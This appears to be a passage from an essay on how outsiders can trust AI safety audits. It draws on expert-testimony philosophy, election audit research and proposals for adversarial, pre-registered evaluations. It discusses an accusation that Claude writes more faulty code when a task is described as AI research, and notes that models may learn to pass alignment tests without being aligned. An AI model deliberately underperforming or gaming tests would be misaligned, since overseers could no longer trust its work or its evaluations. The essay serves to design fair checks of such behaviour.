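Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems when the experts are not independent. Suppose an evaluator would approve a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Its approval takes a listener from 50% confidence that the model is safe to 75%. Approval from a second evaluator with the same record, working separately, would take the listener to 90%. If the second evaluator copies the first, the listener should stay at 75%. Goldman showed that even without copying, the second opinion adds nothing if the second evaluator would be just as likely to agree with the first when the first was wrong as when it was right. Agreement among three evaluators who trained together and share an office may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers, even if none of them copies another.

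On interests, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have been funding the more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But a reader with no other information would be right to prefer the nonprofit studies.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because some claims that only an expert can judge today become easy for anyone to judge later. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An evaluator who predicts that a new filter will stop a known jailbreak builds the same kind of record, since users will soon see whether it does. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic improves its models adds much less to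 its record, because outsiders can't see most of what would confirm it.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, argues for giving up the search for such rules because laypeople facing conflicting experts won't reliably reach a better justified judgment. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what people should do when every available expert may have a bias or an interest of their own, which he suspects is the usual situation. Hardwig advised suspending belief, if possible, when experts disagree. For some claims about AI, that may also be the most reasonable response to an audit.

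### When openness backfires

Companies could publish more so that people have to take less on trust, but three philosophers have given reasons to doubt that this works as well as it sounds.

Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that openness does little to stop deception. People may also write more blandly when they know their words will become public. The doubts that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August risk report fit her point. If a law forced Anthropic to publish the private version, its staff might leave such doubts out of that one too.

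C. Thi Nguyen makes a different objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts who must justify themselves to outsiders come under pressure to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, or to invent such reasons afterwards. If the public judged AI companies by their refusal rates, a safety team might spend its time raising its company's rate even if it thought another danger was more serious. Nguyen accepts that outside scrutiny also catches corruption and bias, so he presents this pressure as a drawback to weigh and not as a case for secrecy.

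Stephen John argued in 2018 that scientists can lose trust they deserve by being honest about how they work, because many people have a false picture of science. He discusses the emails that hackers stole from climate researchers in 2009, in which fairly ordinary scientific behaviour looked like misconduct. METR's report that its team was not unanimous about Anthropic could have the same effect on a reader who expects experts to agree.

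METR's disclosure of its social ties gave SE Gyges material for an attack, as John would have predicted. But SE Gyges also praised METR for its candour, and the ties would have looked much worse if a critic had uncovered them. Similarly, in the vaccine experiments, officials who disclosed a vaccine's bad features gained trust, although fewer people accepted the vaccine. Nguyen's and John's objections are also weaker when the readers are specialists, who can follow the real reasons and know what normal research looks like.

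O'Neill's argument is the hardest to answer by publishing more, though it supports rules against misleading statements, such as the one in California's SB 53. Researchers who study elections have tested whether ordinary people punish honesty about errors.

### Election audits and the people who lost

Officials can verify an election result very well, and large numbers of people still reject it. After many US elections, officials check the count by examining a sample of the paper ballots. In the strictest version, a risk-limiting audit, they decide in advance how high a chance of missing a wrong result they will accept. They often choose the ballots with ten-sided dice, so nobody can know beforehand which ones they will examine.

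Suppose a candidate appears to have won by 10% of the votes. If the other candidate actually won, at least 5% of the ballots must have been miscounted, because switching one ballot between the candidates changes the margin by two votes. Officials who checked 59 ballots at random would then have at most a 5% chance (0.95^59) of finding no miscounted ballots. For the same assurance with a 1% lead, they would need to check 598. The check assumes that nobody has tampered with the paper ballots, so a determined doubter could still distrust the people who stored them.

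*Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) brought together the results of such checks. Yet most Republicans went on doubting that Joe Biden had won legitimately. Between the election and 2023, the share who said they had solid evidence that he hadn't fell from 54% to 33%, while the share who said they only suspected it rose from 15% to 30%. The total share of doubters fell from 69% to 63%, so many seem to have kept their doubts after they stopped claiming solid evidence for them.

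*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on a sample of 2,000 Americans. In one, everyone heard that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also heard that an audit had confirmed the winner, and some of those heard that the audit had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote count. Everyone then rated their confidence that the right candidate had won, that the election was accurate and secure, and that officials had counted votes as intended.

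Hearing only that an audit had confirmed the winner made no measurable difference. Hearing either figure as well slightly raised confidence in the winner, but not in the other two things. Even for the winner, the information explained only 0.6% of the variation in people's answers. Only two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, both narrowly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that audits help, but somewhat better evidence against John's fear, because people who heard about errors were no less confident than people who heard nothing about an audit.

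In a second experiment, people chose three times between two counties whose elections and audits differed at random in six ways. Publishing the audit's results raised confidence most, and withholding them lowered it most. People also preferred audits that covered more ballots. The number of discrepancies the audit found (0, 10 or 100) made no consistent difference.

When a Republican had won, Republicans had more confidence in the election and Democrats had less, so the two effects cancelled out in the full sample. Republicans and independents also strongly preferred an outside contractor to run the audit, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues trace this to the aftermath of the 2020 election, when Republican politicians in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders to re-examine the vote and Democrats came to see those outsiders as partisan.

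In later studies, people saw real audit results. Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, surveyed 2,439 Florida voters. Some saw their own county's audit report, and others saw an interactive website with images of actual ballots from Leon County. The researchers concluded that seeing an audit can raise confidence, that the format matters and that the interactive version shows promise. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes a survey of more than 6,000 Americans, some of whom saw a visual summary of a real audit. The survey ended on 4 November 2024, the day before the election, so respondents did not yet know whether their candidate had lost.

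Voters are much less confident in elections when their candidate loses, though good administration can soften the effect. Across US counties between 2012 and 2022, voters on the losing side were more confident where officials ran elections well, while those on the winning side were confident almost regardless of the quality of administration. Politicians' statements also matter. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters’ Confidence in Elections* suggests that confidence shifted after the 2024 election partly because influential officials stopped denying results. Many of those officials' supporters had also just seen their candidate win, so the two causes are hard to separate, but neither involves better audits.

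This comparison is discouraging for AI in some ways. An election asks voters one clear question, the evidence is the ballots they marked, and both parties can send observers to the count. Claims about AI models are vaguer, and the company making the claim owns most of the evidence. If audits raise confidence only a little under the better conditions of an election, a report on a filter probably won't do more for people who already think the company is lying.

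But beliefs about elections are closely tied to party loyalty, unlike beliefs about whether Claude writes bad code. Most people have no fixed opinion about Claude's code, so evidence may sway them more. Stewart (2022) also distinguishes confidence in how officials conduct an election from trust in the wider electoral process and from belief in the government's legitimacy. Likewise, people could accept a test of OpenAI's filter and still distrust OpenAI, but the test would have settled the question it was meant to answer.

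### Should evaluators publish the evidence or the verdict?

People who want more outside scrutiny of AI companies disagree about what is missing. Cotra thinks evidence is missing. Companies make too few precise claims for anyone to verify, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Even good scores on alignment tests may show only that a model has learned to do well on the tests. The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly argued that companies usually don't explain why their results on dangerous abilities indicate safety.

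She would therefore have outside investigators work less like auditors and more like scientists, who form hypotheses about a risk, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Companies would learn from the published results, which include details that competitors find socially and legally hard to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from fast progress than the companies' employees do, could join the discussion. Other researchers could see which evaluators do careful work, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

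With that last benefit, readers would still have to believe that METR was not lying about what it saw, but they would not have to accept its judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra's example is the Hugging Face report, which describes its methods in an appendix. She tells careful readers that their interpretation is "about as good as mine", but the investigators did not publish their prompts or code. In July she had written approvingly in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) of a far more radical scheme under which the United States and China would let each other see all AI research.

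Brundage and colleagues think that publishing alone can't produce well-founded trust. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and interpreting those details takes expertise. Outsiders are also right to be sceptical when companies assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as accountants do. Anthropic gives much the same reasons for relying on evaluators.

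The two positions are more similar than they first appear. Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property, and Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to explain their reasoning, with methods that others can reproduce where feasible. Both want outsiders to see non-public material, and neither would accept only a verdict that a model is safe. Both also want someone to check the evaluators' work. Cotra wants the wider scientific community to do this. Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and charities to pay for public assessments of auditors' work, in addition to the proposed inspections of auditors by an official body.

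People still disagree about whose judgment readers should rely on when the evidence has to stay secret. METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic gave readers the kind of verdict that Cotra distrusts, without the inspectors that Brundage and colleagues would add.

### What would persuade a doubter?

A check persuades people when they think it would have come out differently if the claim were false. Doubters usually have a particular reason to think the result would have been the same, and a well-designed check can address several of those reasons before anyone sees the result.

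Critics may suspect that the company chose its measure after seeing the numbers. Suppose a safeguard does nothing, and a company tries ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of making the safeguard look effective by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Before the test, the company should therefore state the claim, the measure and the passing score, and the critics should say what result would change their minds.

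Both sides need to accept the test before it starts, because whoever loses will find faults in it afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman encouraged scientists who disagreed to do this, and called it adversarial collaboration. Officials roll dice at an election audit for the same reason, so that neither party can complain that the other picked the ballots.

The choice of auditor matters at least as much. Republicans and Democrats understood "independent" differently, and Anthropic and its critics will probably differ too. The two sides could borrow a method from labour arbitration in the United States, where each party strikes names from a list until one is left. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. Hugging Face is a promising choice because it is known for open models and has no obvious reason to flatter a company that keeps its own closed, but Anthropic's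 critics did not choose it.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models, although Curi reports that some people consider this unlikely. A rival's approval would be very persuasive. Cleo, the suspicious listener in the earlier example, was 38% confident that a model was safe, and a pass from a friendly tester raised that only to 40%. If a hostile tester would pass a safe model with probability 0.6 and an unsafe one with probability 0.02, its pass would raise Cleo's confidence to 95%. But the company would have reason to object, since this tester would fail four in ten safe models.

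The report should also show what was left out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. These marks let a reader discount particular conclusions instead of doubting all of them. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had sent the company more than two dozen questions. It would also help to know who asked for each removal and whether the missing material made the conclusion stronger or weaker. Such notes won't remove all suspicion, since readers in the redaction experiment found documents with black boxes less convincing even when they saw a reason for the redactions.

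The dispute over Claude's code shows how this could work. Anthropic could state in advance that Claude makes no more mistakes when a user describes a task as AI research than when the user describes it as something else. The two sides would agree on 400 tasks from customers' ordinary work and on an auditor, who would give Claude each task under both descriptions. Graders who didn't know which description Claude had received would count the faults. If about 10% of the programs had faults, chance alone would rarely make the two fault rates differ by more than about four percentage points. The limit on AI research skills that Anthropic announced for Fable 5.2 should affect both versions of each task equally, because the work is the same.

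Some accusers might reject any result, and Anthropic might refuse to take part. But most people who read about the dispute had made no accusation, and they would at least learn which side had turned down a fair test.
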